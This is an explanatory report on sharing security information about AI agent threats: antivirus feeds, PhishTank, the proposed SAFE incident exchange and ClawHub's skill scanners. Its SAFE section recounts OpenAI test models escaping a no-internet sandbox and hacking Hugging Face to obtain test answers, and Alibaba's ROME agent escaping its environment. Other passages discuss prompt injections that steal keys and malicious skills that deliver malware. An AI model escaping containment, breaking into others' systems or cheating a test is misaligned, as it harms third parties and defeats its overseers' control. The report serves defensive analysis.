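Requiring ten flags makes sense if ten companies have each examined the domain. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky tested whether companies examine files themselves before flagging them, following an experiment by a German computer magazine. The magazine had made one harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

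Kaspersky describes its larger version in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. It made 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them to its own product, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the files with fake detections. Kaspersky gives no result for the other ten, which could have served as a control group, so it is harder to tell copying from coincidence.

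In WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), ESET's researchers objected to the test. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and one company had called them "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. Some products might also have flagged the files because of general features, such as the tool used to build them. Kaspersky accepted that this explained some cases. Within weeks the two sides had largely settled their dispute, and in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* they jointly called the spread of false positives between vendors a major issue.

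A similar test by the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web supports the same conclusion. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged the files almost immediately, and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web itself had never flagged them. The files hadn't changed, so copying seems the most likely reason for the increase.

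Antivirus companies have reason to copy one another's verdicts because they receive tens of thousands of samples a day and can't examine them all by hand. Kaspersky also blamed cheap product tests, which treated a file as malicious if enough scanners flagged it, so a company lost points for correctly passing a harmless file that others had flagged. Copying also makes sabotage possible. In 2015 Reuters quoted anonymous former employees who said Kaspersky had deliberately tricked rivals into flagging good files, which Eugene Kaspersky denied. Even without sabotage, one false verdict from a respected company could spread to a dozen.

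In mid-May 2020 one VirusTotal scanner, AegisLab WebGuard, began flagging far more of the domains on the coalition's list than before. Bouwman and colleagues suspect that it had started importing the list. If so, its flags would have looked like confirmation of the coalition's verdicts but only repeated them.

### What the blocklist added

The researchers compared the list with two existing defences. The companies that run and sell domain names can suspend a domain, and Google Safe Browsing makes the major browsers show a warning. One of these defences had acted before the coalition on 58.4% of the listed domains. Google was first for 96% of the listed domains that it flagged.

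The case for the list is the remaining 41.6% of domains, which others acted against later or never. For pandemic-themed domains, the figure was 74.9%. But nearly all of the listed domains already had several VirusTotal flags, so some security products presumably protected their customers from them already. The coalition mostly collected scattered commercial knowledge and gave it to people who hadn't paid for it, which is useful but isn't what its 4,000 volunteers had signed up to do.

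Quad9, a free service that looks up domain names and blocks malicious ones, adopted the list on May 6, 2020. The table compares Quad9's coverage before that date with that of the other defences.

| Measure | All listed domains | Pandemic-themed domains |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended or flagged by Google before listing | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Flagged by Google at any time | 60.6% | 24.6% |
| Blocked by Quad9 before it adopted the list (lowest point) | 30% | 70% |

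The study's conclusion that the list helped most against pandemic threats held for people who relied on browser warnings, but the last row shows that it didn't hold for Quad9 users. Quad9 already blocked most of the pandemic-themed domains, so its users gained more from the ordinary phishing entries. A deployer can't tell what a feed will add without comparing it with the defences they already have.

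Sophos AI credits the list with more than 10 million blocks by Quad9. That count can overstate how many threats the list stopped, because one infected computer can try the same domain thousands of times, and a block doesn't show that the domain was malicious.

The list seems to have had few false positives, but the evidence is thin. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 newly listed domains within four hours and judged three to be legitimate, or about 1%. However, 71% were already unreachable, and most of the others were parked or redirected visitors. They could class only 29 sites as abusive or legitimate, and the three legitimate ones were about 10% of those.

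The coalition rarely removed domains from its list, except in a general reset in April and when owners of wrongly listed domains joined the Slack workspace to ask for removal. The list stopped changing on December 6, 2020, but stayed online, so any system that kept loading it could go on blocking domains that had since been cleaned up. *covid19 related*, a public collection of pandemic threat data, dropped a file taken from the coalition's Slack "due to false positives".

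### Votes instead of scanners

In June 2020 the coalition introduced a bot that let any member judge a domain, which would have reduced its dependence on VirusTotal, but by then most members had stopped taking part. PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, had already tried this approach on a large scale. Its users submitted web addresses and voted on whether each one was a phishing site.

Moore and Clayton's *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (2008) examined 200,908 submissions from February to September 2007. Two organisations had supplied 62% of them. Although 3,798 people took part, 25 moderators cast 74% of the 881,511 votes. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share with more than x votes was close to (x/30)^−0.646. By that formula, about 23% of them cast more than 300 votes and 5% more than 3,000. Because such a group has no typical level of activity,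 a limit on votes per person would either be too high to stop an attacker or would block the people who cast most of the votes.

The votes were mostly right. Moore and Clayton found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed. Of these, 39 had wrongly labelled sites as phishing, including those of banks and, for a time, ebay.com. The count is a minimum because it includes only mistakes that someone had disputed. Voters had been unanimous in 12 of the 42 cases.

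Newcomers made more mistakes, with voters rejecting 44% of the submissions from people who submitted only once, compared with 1.2% for the most active submitters. People who often voted on disputed sites also tended to vote on the same ones. The 161 such users overlapped 413 times, when chance would predict about five. Some of that excess is a result of the researchers selecting these users for voting on disputed sites, which were only about 3% of the total. Moore and Clayton think honest people were making the same mistakes, though they couldn't rule out collusion or one person with several accounts.

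A good voting record was easy to get. Since 97% of submissions really were phishing, an account that voted "phish" every time would look 97% accurate, and its owner could later use that record to defend a phishing site or label a bank's site as phishing. PhishTank told the researchers that it gave accurate voters more weight, but that doesn't help against this strategy. A strict rule that ignored everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would have excluded 44% of submitters.

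Voting was also slow. Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a private company's list over four weeks. For ordinary phishing sites on both lists, PhishTank received the report 11 minutes earlier on average but confirmed the site about 16 hours later than the company, where a single employee probably made the decision.

### Why absence from a feed is weak evidence

The same comparison also gives an estimate of how much a feed misses. If two feeds look for the same threats independently, the share of one feed's entries that also appear in the other estimates the other's coverage. The company listed 8,730 ordinary phishing sites and PhishTank had 5,711 of them, which suggests that PhishTank caught about 65%. The true figure was probably lower, because both lists apparently received reports from the same organisation, which accounted for 63% of the submissions they had in common.

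Most feeds overlap far less. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses over almost eight months, grouped by the kind of attack they tracked. Among addresses that had scanned other machines for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for password guessing and over 97% for the four other categories. Eight feeds of malicious file hashes also overlapped little.

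Low overlap doesn't prove low coverage, since two feeds may watch different parts of the internet. Li and colleagues therefore checked the scanning feeds against traffic to a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Ordinary traffic has little reason to go there, so scanning is easy to spot. In three months, 20.7 million addresses scanned the block, and the nine feeds together contained less than 2% of them. Even among machines that scanned more than 10,000 of the block's addresses in a day, the feeds together covered only around 10%.

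More recent work still finds large gaps. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media. Each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of those indicators, though some of the indicators could be false alarms. Paid feeds may have large gaps too. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier finding that two leading paid vendors overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on the attackers they tracked.

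In the earlier marketplace of 30,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, a skill picked at random has a 1 in 300 chance of being malicious. If a feed lists 2% of the malicious skills and no harmless ones, 98 malicious skills remain among the 29,998 unlisted ones, so the chance for an unlisted skill is 1 in 306. A deployer who checks the feed therefore learns almost nothing about an unlisted skill. With 65% coverage, the chance would fall to 1 in 855, which is a real improvement, but 35 malicious skills would still be unlisted.

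### From domains to prompts

Prompt feeds will probably also depend on a few contributors, as PhishTank and the coalition did. Agents don't lose interest the way volunteers do, but one owner with a hundred agents could dominate a feed more thoroughly than any PhishTank user. The coalition's trouble with VirusTotal should also recur in prompt feeds. If maintainers publish only the prompts that existing filters catch, they will discard the reports that subscribers need most.

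Prompt feeds are likely to overlap even less if they compare exact text, since rewording a prompt is easier than registering a new domain. PhishTank had a mild form of this problem with the rock-phish gang, which put a unique code in each web address. The gang's 3,260 domains accounted for 60% of all submissions, and volunteers cast 550,851 votes on these largely duplicate addresses. PhishTank could have grouped the addresses by domain. A prompt has no part that an attacker must pay to change, so a prompt feed would need looser matching, such as Nova rules.

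The findings on timing may not carry over to malicious prompts. Phishing sites often disappear within days, so a delay of 16 hours matters a lot. A malicious prompt can keep working for as long as models follow it, so a late report may still be useful. The coalition often reported a domain after someone else had already dealt with it for everyone. This may happen less often to a prompt feed because no registrar can suspend a prompt, although model developers who train their own filters may still act first.

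## SAFE: a proposed exchange for AI agent incidents

MoltThreats and the coalition's blocklist both share short items such as a domain or a rule. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is still only a proposal, would collect full records of what an agent did when something went wrong. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July 2026, published a draft for comment on August 4, when the alliance had more than 120 members. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the exchange as a way to learn from failures that companies now investigate in private.

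The draft appeared two weeks after OpenAI admitted to one such failure, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts. On July 16, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could attack software, with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

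THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the alliance moved under the governance of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, on September 2. At that point the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. No final version or working exchange seems to have appeared publicly since then, so as of early December 2026 SAFE has no results to assess.

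### What members would report, and when

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an incident if an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but didn't. Members would have to report a break-in regardless of intent, even if they or their agent believed the target was a simulation.

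That makes the duty easier to apply than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds of incident in those laws involve actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach under any of these laws. They also object that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until it has done the kind of investigation a report is meant to start. It is much easier to tell whether an agent entered another company's system.

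The timetable below combines the deadlines from Axios with one that Cybersecurity Dive adds, for telling customers.

| Time allowed | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
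| 90 days | Provides an update on remediation |

A deployer that is neither a victim nor a customer might therefore learn nothing for a month. Even then it might learn little, because security, legal and investigative constraints can limit the public report. MoltThreats, by comparison, delivers an approved entry within two days. SAFE would be too slow to warn most deployers of an attack in progress, but it would be useful for fixing weaknesses that stay open for months.

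A preliminary report can also be wrong about whose fault an incident was. SAFE's reviews would cover whether a cloud, data or tool supplier had undermined the controls the member relied on, and a supplier might be blamed publicly before the investigation ends. The 2025 dispute between Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Perplexity, an AI search company, shows how hard it can be to settle such an accusation.

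### What a trace adds to an indicator

Members would have to preserve the evidence behind each report. THE Journal's list includes prompts, traces, tool calls, logs, configurations, model and safeguard versions, credentials, and records of what humans approved. A trace is a step-by-step record of what the agent read, what its model produced and what actions followed. Much of it comes from the harness, the software that gives the model context and carries out its tool calls. In an interview with Axios, Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder.

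For the malicious weather server in the MoltThreats instructions, a feed entry gives the server's name and the address to which it sends stolen keys. A deployer can block both and search its logs for them, but if it finds no match, it learns very little about the next server of this kind. A trace might show that the agent connected to the server without asking anyone, that the server could read every key on the machine, and that the network let it send data anywhere. The deployer can check its own systems for these weaknesses even if it has never come across the server. It can also replay the incident by giving an isolated copy of its agent the same inputs and some fake keys, then checking whether the keys get out. The test works just as well if the attacker has since renamed the server.

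Some failures have no indicator. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue and no signature to match (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The OpenAI incident is a partial exception, since its agents exploited a software flaw that someone could patch. But another company couldn't learn from the patch whether its own test environment would have contained the agents.

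Recording traces seems practical at scale. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a system at Uber that reconstructs each chain of events from prompt to outcome and covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. It also describes RAMPART, a Microsoft tool that turns incidents into tests developers can rerun whenever their software changes. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish such reusable tests, along with detection rules and recommended configurations. Most deployers would probably see only this published material, because the incident reports are confidential.

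Traces can also help establish who was responsible. In a reader comment under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores recalls an incident in which ROME, an agent Alibaba was training, escaped its environment. A cloud firewall detected the activity, and the team at first assumed it was an ordinary security breach. They realised it was their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps against their training records.

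Two sets of records are also harder to falsify than one. OpenAI could alter its own logs of the July incident, but not Hugging Face's. For a near miss inside one company, there may be no second set, and SAFE would have to trust the company not to leave out embarrassing steps. If the company had given an outsider a hash of each log at the time, SAFE could detect later edits, but not steps the company never recorded.

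### Why a replay can mislead

If a deployer's agent leaks the fake keys in even one replay, the deployer knows the agent has a problem. A replay without a leak is much weaker evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent leaks the keys in a share r of runs, the chance that it leaks nothing in n independent replays is (1 − r)ⁿ.

In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, the highest rate at which any model obeyed the injections was 8%. An agent with that failure rate would pass all ten replays of an attack 43% of the time, and it would take 36 replays to bring that chance below 5%. If the agent fails only 1% of the time, it would take 299 replays, and a deployer might reasonably stop long before then. Yet such an agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once if it meets the attack 100 times.

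A replay is more conclusive when it tests a control outside the model. If the network blocks every address that isn't on an approved list, the keys can't reach the attacker's address whatever the model decides. THE Journal mentions several recommendations of this kind, such as blocking outgoing connections by default and listing the targets an agent may contact. Other deployers may therefore learn more from a trace by looking at which control was missing than by looking at which words fooled the model.

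A web page that carried an injection in July may be harmless or gone by August, and some sites show agents different text from what people see, so the evidence has to include the page exactly as the agent received it. The model may also be unavailable. OpenAI hadn't released one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, so outsiders couldn't rerun an attack on it. They would have to work out how far the report applies to the models they use. Arnold and Llerena list details that would help, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, and how their safeguards differed from those of public versions. OpenAI's first public account left these questions open.

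Private data is another problem. A trace from a customer-service agent contains customers' messages, and the evidence list includes credentials. The company can cancel the credentials and replace real names with invented ones, usually without spoiling the test. But if something in a particular private document caused the agent to fail, removing the document also removes the cause of the failure. Others could also use a full trace of a successful attack to repeat it. These are good reasons to publish tests instead of raw traces, though deployers then have to trust SAFE's reading of evidence they can't see.

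### The case for keeping quiet

A company that reports an incident bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose reporting costs the company L, including legal fees and lost customers, and keeping quiet costs it M if someone else exposes the incident. If the chance of exposure is d, keeping quiet costs dM on average, so reporting is cheaper only if d is greater than L/M. If M is twice L, for example, the company does better to report only when it thinks exposure is more likely than not.

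OpenAI's victim had already found and announced the break-in, so d, the chance of getting caught, was presumably high. For a near miss that nobody outside the company saw, d might be 2%, and getting caught would have to do the company 50 times as much harm as reporting before silence became the worse choice. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, but that also makes them the safest reports for a company to withhold.

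A safe harbour, a legal promise not to penalise those who report, would help by lowering L. Axios reports that SAFE has none. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from a company that sells AI agents, quotes the draft as leaving the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the preserved evidence. This matters most for incidents that nobody else has noticed, because a company that already expects a lawsuit generally has to keep its evidence anyway.

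Confidentiality would also lower L if it held, but removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Very few companies have an unreleased model capable of hacking another firm, so readers could easily guess whose model was involved in such an incident. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

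Companies can also choose not to join. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, although models from both had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. SAFE as proposed would not have required either company to report those incidents.

### What NASA offers pilots

The Linux Foundation and Nvidia both name NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the CircleID article and holds a commercial pilot's licence, once used it. Another transmission had blocked the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and he briefly flew into controlled airspace he should have stayed out of. The mistake had no consequences, but he reported it to NASA because the same confusion could have been fatal elsewhere.

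He had good reason to trust the arrangement, because NASA runs the scheme but has no power to punish pilots. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), promises not to seek reports that would identify people, and NASA promises not to release them. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), NASA returns the identifying strip of the form to the reporter, keeps no copy, and has received over a million reports without exposing anyone's identity. A federal regulation quoted in NASA slides (2021) bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which the scheme excludes.

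In return for the report, the FAA waives the penalty if it learns of the violation some other way. According to NASA, the violation must be inadvertent, the pilot must have reported it within 10 days, and the pilot must have no violation on record from the previous five years.

SAFE has no equivalent of the waiver or the regulation. Its draft lists removing identities as a principle, but the reports would go to an industry-created body with governments as observers. The Linux Foundation's role makes it less likely that one vendor could control the findings, but Accascina sees no public institution in the proposal that could fill NASA's role. He wants reports kept confidential and lessons published by default, and he doesn't want the company involved to decide alone whether publication is safe.

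Copying NASA's protections might not be enough, however. Flores notes that air traffic controllers can see what a pilot does without any report. Pilots value a waiver because they may well get caught, but an AI company has little use for immunity if nobody else can see its near miss. He also doubts that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. And because NASA's scheme excludes accidents and crimes, a close copy might cover an agent that tried to get into a system and failed, but not one that broke into another company.

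The comparison with flight recorders also conflates two separate arrangements. Accident investigators use flight recorders, while NASA's scheme relies on volunteered written accounts. SAFE would ask companies to volunteer the equivalent of the flight recording, which reveals far more than a written account.

### Sharing without a safe harbour

SAFE's supporters reply that security companies already share threat information and will share this too. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to take part. The COVID-19 coalition is some evidence for this, since security companies supplied nearly all of its list. But they were sharing criminals' domains, which is weak evidence that companies would disclose their own failures, as a SAFE report would often do.

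American companies also have some legal protection when they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers the exchange of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and between companies. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections: companies don't face antitrust liability for sharing, they keep trade-secret protection, and no one can obtain the material through a freedom-of-information request. The act also limits what federal agencies can do with the information.

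Parts of a SAFE report might qualify, such as a description of the flaw an agent exploited. But the act protects a company only from liability for sharing information, so the company would still have to answer for any hacking its agent did.

The supporters can point to the act's lapse from October 1, 2025, until Congress restored it on November 12. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. Perhaps companies care less about legal protection than their lobbyists say. But six weeks is a short test, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the act.

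The cyber information sharing act lapsed again early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026), and after further short extensions it is set to expire on December 11. The House's annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate's version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants free-speech provisions in return for a long renewal. The House text would also add a definition of AI to the act (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). A congressman said on December 5 that another stopgap budget is likely, this time into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). Earlier stopgaps have extended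 the act, so this one may too.

### Two other channels

OpenAI and Anthropic share some information with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Google and Microsoft. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Because the group is small, each company can notice if another takes information and gives none. But the agreement covers sharing among members, so a deployer benefits mainly when a member uses what it learns to fix a model.

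FLARE-AI, launched in June 2026, is for people who find flaws in AI systems, including flaws that haven't yet caused an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. They also have to separately contact each developer whose model may have the same flaw. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. People have less reason to stay silent about someone else's flaw than a company has about its own, so FLARE-AI may avoid SAFE's main difficulty. However, outsiders usually can't see the developer's logs, so they can supply the prompt and the output but not the full trace.

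## ClawHub's warning labels: when scanners disagree about a skill

Deployers who don't subscribe to a threat feed may still see shared security information in the label on a skill's download page. ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw, puts such labels on the skills it lists. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can execute commands, edit files and use the network.

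The labels are a response to a wave of malware at the start of 2026. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub between January 27 and February 1. The skills posed as software such as cryptocurrency trading tools and social media utilities. On February 2, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) described a single ClawHub account, hightower6eu, with 314 skills, all of which VirusTotal judged malicious. Those skills made up about a tenth of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed by then.

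No antivirus engine flagged "Yahoo Finance", one of the 314, because the package held almost no code. Like google-workspace, it told users to download and run a program as a prerequisite. On a Mac, that program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal detected the danger through Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model to read a skill's instructions and scripts and summarise what they would do. Code Insight also flagged many skills whose authors seemed careless rather than malicious like hightower6eu, for example because they had left passwords in the code. Users may want to avoid those skills too.

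### How ClawHub decides on a label

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub computes a hash of each skill, looks it up in VirusTotal's database and uploads the skill for analysis if it finds no match (The Hacker News, 2026). Under the February rules, ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight rated "benign", added a warning to those rated "suspicious" and blocked downloads of those rated "malicious". It rescanned skills daily in case a harmless one turned malicious. OpenClaw told users that scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean result didn't mean a skill was safe.

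Users could also hide a skill by reporting it. Under its early 2026 rules, ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three unique reports until a moderator restored it. Each user could have 20 reports open at a time, so four accounts could hide 20 skills at once. Reporting required only a sign-in, while publishing required a GitHub account at least a week old. A publisher could therefore have used a few spare accounts to hide a rival's skills in a small Sybil attack, at the risk of a ban if a moderator noticed.

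The late-November rules no longer mention this threshold. According to a copy of ClawHub's staff guide posted on SkillsMP, a moderator confirms a report before hiding the skill. This protects publishers better, but a dangerous skill that only users have spotted now stays up until a moderator reviews the report.

By mid-May, according to ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, Code Insight's verdict was advisory and could no longer hide a skill by itself. Most labels depended on ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, in which a language model reads the skill, its metadata and other scanners' results. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill does what it declares. For example, it treats using a declared access key as normal, but not secretly sending that key to someone else.

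ClawHub also ran a static scanner, which searches a skill's files for dangerous patterns without running them. If it found a malicious signature, ClawHub placed the publisher under a moderation hold, which hid all of that publisher's skills and any they added later. Such a hold on hightower6eu would have hidden 314 skills at once, but the rule is risky for honest publishers with many skills. If the scanner wrongly found a malicious signature in one of every 1,000 harmless skills, a publisher with 100 harmless skills would have a 9.5% chance of having them all hidden. An administrator could lift a mistaken hold, which restored the skills unless ClawHub had another reason to hide them.

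By June, ClawHub's pages used the labels "Pass", "Review", "Warn" and "Malicious". OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that "Review" means a skill may well be legitimate, but users should read the findings before installing it. A separate risk level, from low to high, indicates how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts from a user's account might get "Review" and medium risk even if nothing is wrong with it. This system is an improvement on the earlier label "suspicious", which covered both powerful skills and dishonest ones.

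In July, OpenClaw still listed VirusTotal as part of the audit. Its current page lists two scanners, Nvidia's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), along with ClawScan's risk analysis. A.I.G raised many false alarms in Guo and colleagues' tests, so ClawHub has good reason to use it only as evidence for ClawScan and not let it block skills by itself. Attackers can evade all of these checks. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

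### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) compared three kinds of scanner on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills as of May 31, 2026. VirusTotal combined the results of about 70 antivirus engines and web-reputation services. ClawHub's static scanner searched for patterns such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands. SkillSpector used both patterns and a language model to look for risky instructions and permissions. Staff at OpenClaw and Nvidia wrote the study, and OpenClaw published it, so both organisations were assessing their own tools.

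At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, or 53%. Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the collection.

The 81.9% figure is largely due to how many skills SkillSpector flags. It flagged 49% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the static scanner, and it accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag. The other two scanners flagged too few skills to match most of SkillSpector's flags. Agreement was much higher for the skills they did flag. When the static scanner flagged a skill, at least one other scanner did too 82% of the time, and for VirusTotal the figure was 65%.

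However, a scanner that flags about half of all skills will often agree with the others by chance. If the three scanners flagged skills independently at their actual rates, all three would flag about 0.25% of skills (0.077 × 0.066 × 0.487), or 167. In fact, all three flagged 468, which is 2.8 times as many. Koc and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was never above 0.082 for any pair of these scanners.

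The rates also depend on what counts as a flag. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned, and OpenClaw's own scanner 42%. By the end of May, VirusTotal's rate was about 8%. This is probably because the March figure included Code Insight's verdicts and the May figure only antivirus and reputation results, though the marketplace had also roughly quadrupled in size. A deployer comparing a March label with a May one could easily have concluded that a skill had become safer when ClawHub had only changed its method.

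The table compares the scanners' flags with ClawScan's final verdicts.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static scanner flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

These verdicts are not ground truth, so the table can't show which scanner is right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, and Koc and colleagues warn that a different model could set a different threshold between clean and suspicious. ClawHub had changed models shortly before, and its *Plugin Publisher* (2026) page shows a "suspicious" verdict that the smaller gpt-5-mini made in April with high confidence. ClawScan also receives the scanners' results before it gives a verdict, so a scanner may match the verdict because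 it influenced it.

In the bottom row, SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, but those 14 were the only ones for which it had a result. The study counts the 192 missing results as no flag. The row therefore doesn't show whether SkillSpector overlooks malware. Koc and colleagues take it as evidence that the scanners specialise, since VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged few.

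ClawScan rates more than a third of the marketplace's skills "suspicious". If ESET's rough rate of one malicious skill in 300 held across the marketplace, about 225 skills would be malicious. Even if ClawScan had rated all 225 suspicious or malicious, they would make up less than 1% of the skills with either verdict. Koc and colleagues describe "suspicious" as advice to review a skill before trusting it, which seems the only defensible reading.

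### Why a malware scanner and a permission scanner differ

A malware scanner checks whether a skill's files match or resemble harmful software. A permission scanner checks what the skill would let an agent do and whether the description makes that clear. A skill can pass either check and fail the other. The "Yahoo Finance" skill contained no malware, but its instructions led to malware. OpenClaw said when it added SkillSpector to ClawHub that malware scanning was a relatively solved problem, but detecting risks like hidden instructions was not.

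The opposite case is the granola skill, which copies a user's meeting notes to local files using a desktop app's login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, against an average of 22 for skills with a clean verdict. ClawScan rated it clean because it does what its description says and the description explains how. Both results seem reasonable, but no scanner can decide for a deployer whether to accept the risk. Someone who wants their notes copied will accept it, while a law firm may not want an agent to have any access to its meetings.

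An honest author can also publish a risky skill. A known OpenClaw maintainer wrote one that controls Roku television devices, and ClawScan rated it suspicious because it also accepted commands through Telegram without clear access control. Nobody suspected the maintainer of malice, but the skill could still have let strangers control a user's television, and possibly more.

Some kinds of warning separate suspicious skills from clean ones better than others. Many useful skills are meant to send data somewhere, and SkillSpector's warning about data leaving the computer is only weakly associated with suspicion. It appeared on 3.9% of suspicious skills and 2.9% of clean ones. Koc and colleagues observe that it appeared on more clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996), but there are many more clean skills overall. Warnings about dangerous code execution separate the groups far better, appearing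 on 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones.

The COVID-19 coalition dealt with unreliable scanners by requiring ten of them to agree. A similar rule would work badly here because the scanners look for different things. Requiring two of the three to flag a skill would cut flagged skills from 35,600 to 6,447. But the totals in the table imply that at most 34 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict had two flags, so the rule would miss at least 172 of them. Some of those misses come from SkillSpector's missing results, but even with complete results, there is no reason to expect a malware scanner to confirm a warning about excessive permissions.

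A "malicious" verdict doesn't always mean malware either. For 50 of the 206 skills with that verdict, no scanner flagged the skill, and ClawScan relied on its origin, metadata and moderation history. ClawHub also refuses some tools because of what they do to third parties. One skill, called browse, advertised ways to get past the tests that websites use to keep bots out. It might have done what its users wanted, but it would have harmed the websites.

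### The contested label on MoltThreats

MoltThreats is PromptIntel's skill for connecting an agent to the threat feed described earlier. In April 2026, its ClawHub page showed a "Benign" verdict from VirusTotal. Directly below, ClawHub's own review rated the skill "Suspicious" with medium confidence, so ClawHub was warning users about a security tool.

The review gave reasons that anyone could check. ClawHub's record for the skill listed no required access keys, but the skill can't work without a PromptIntel key. The skill's instructions also forbid the agent's model from starting it unprompted, but ClawHub's settings allowed this. The review added that users should decide whether to give an outside feed so much control over what their agent does. It rated the installation itself as very low risk because the skill contains no code to install.

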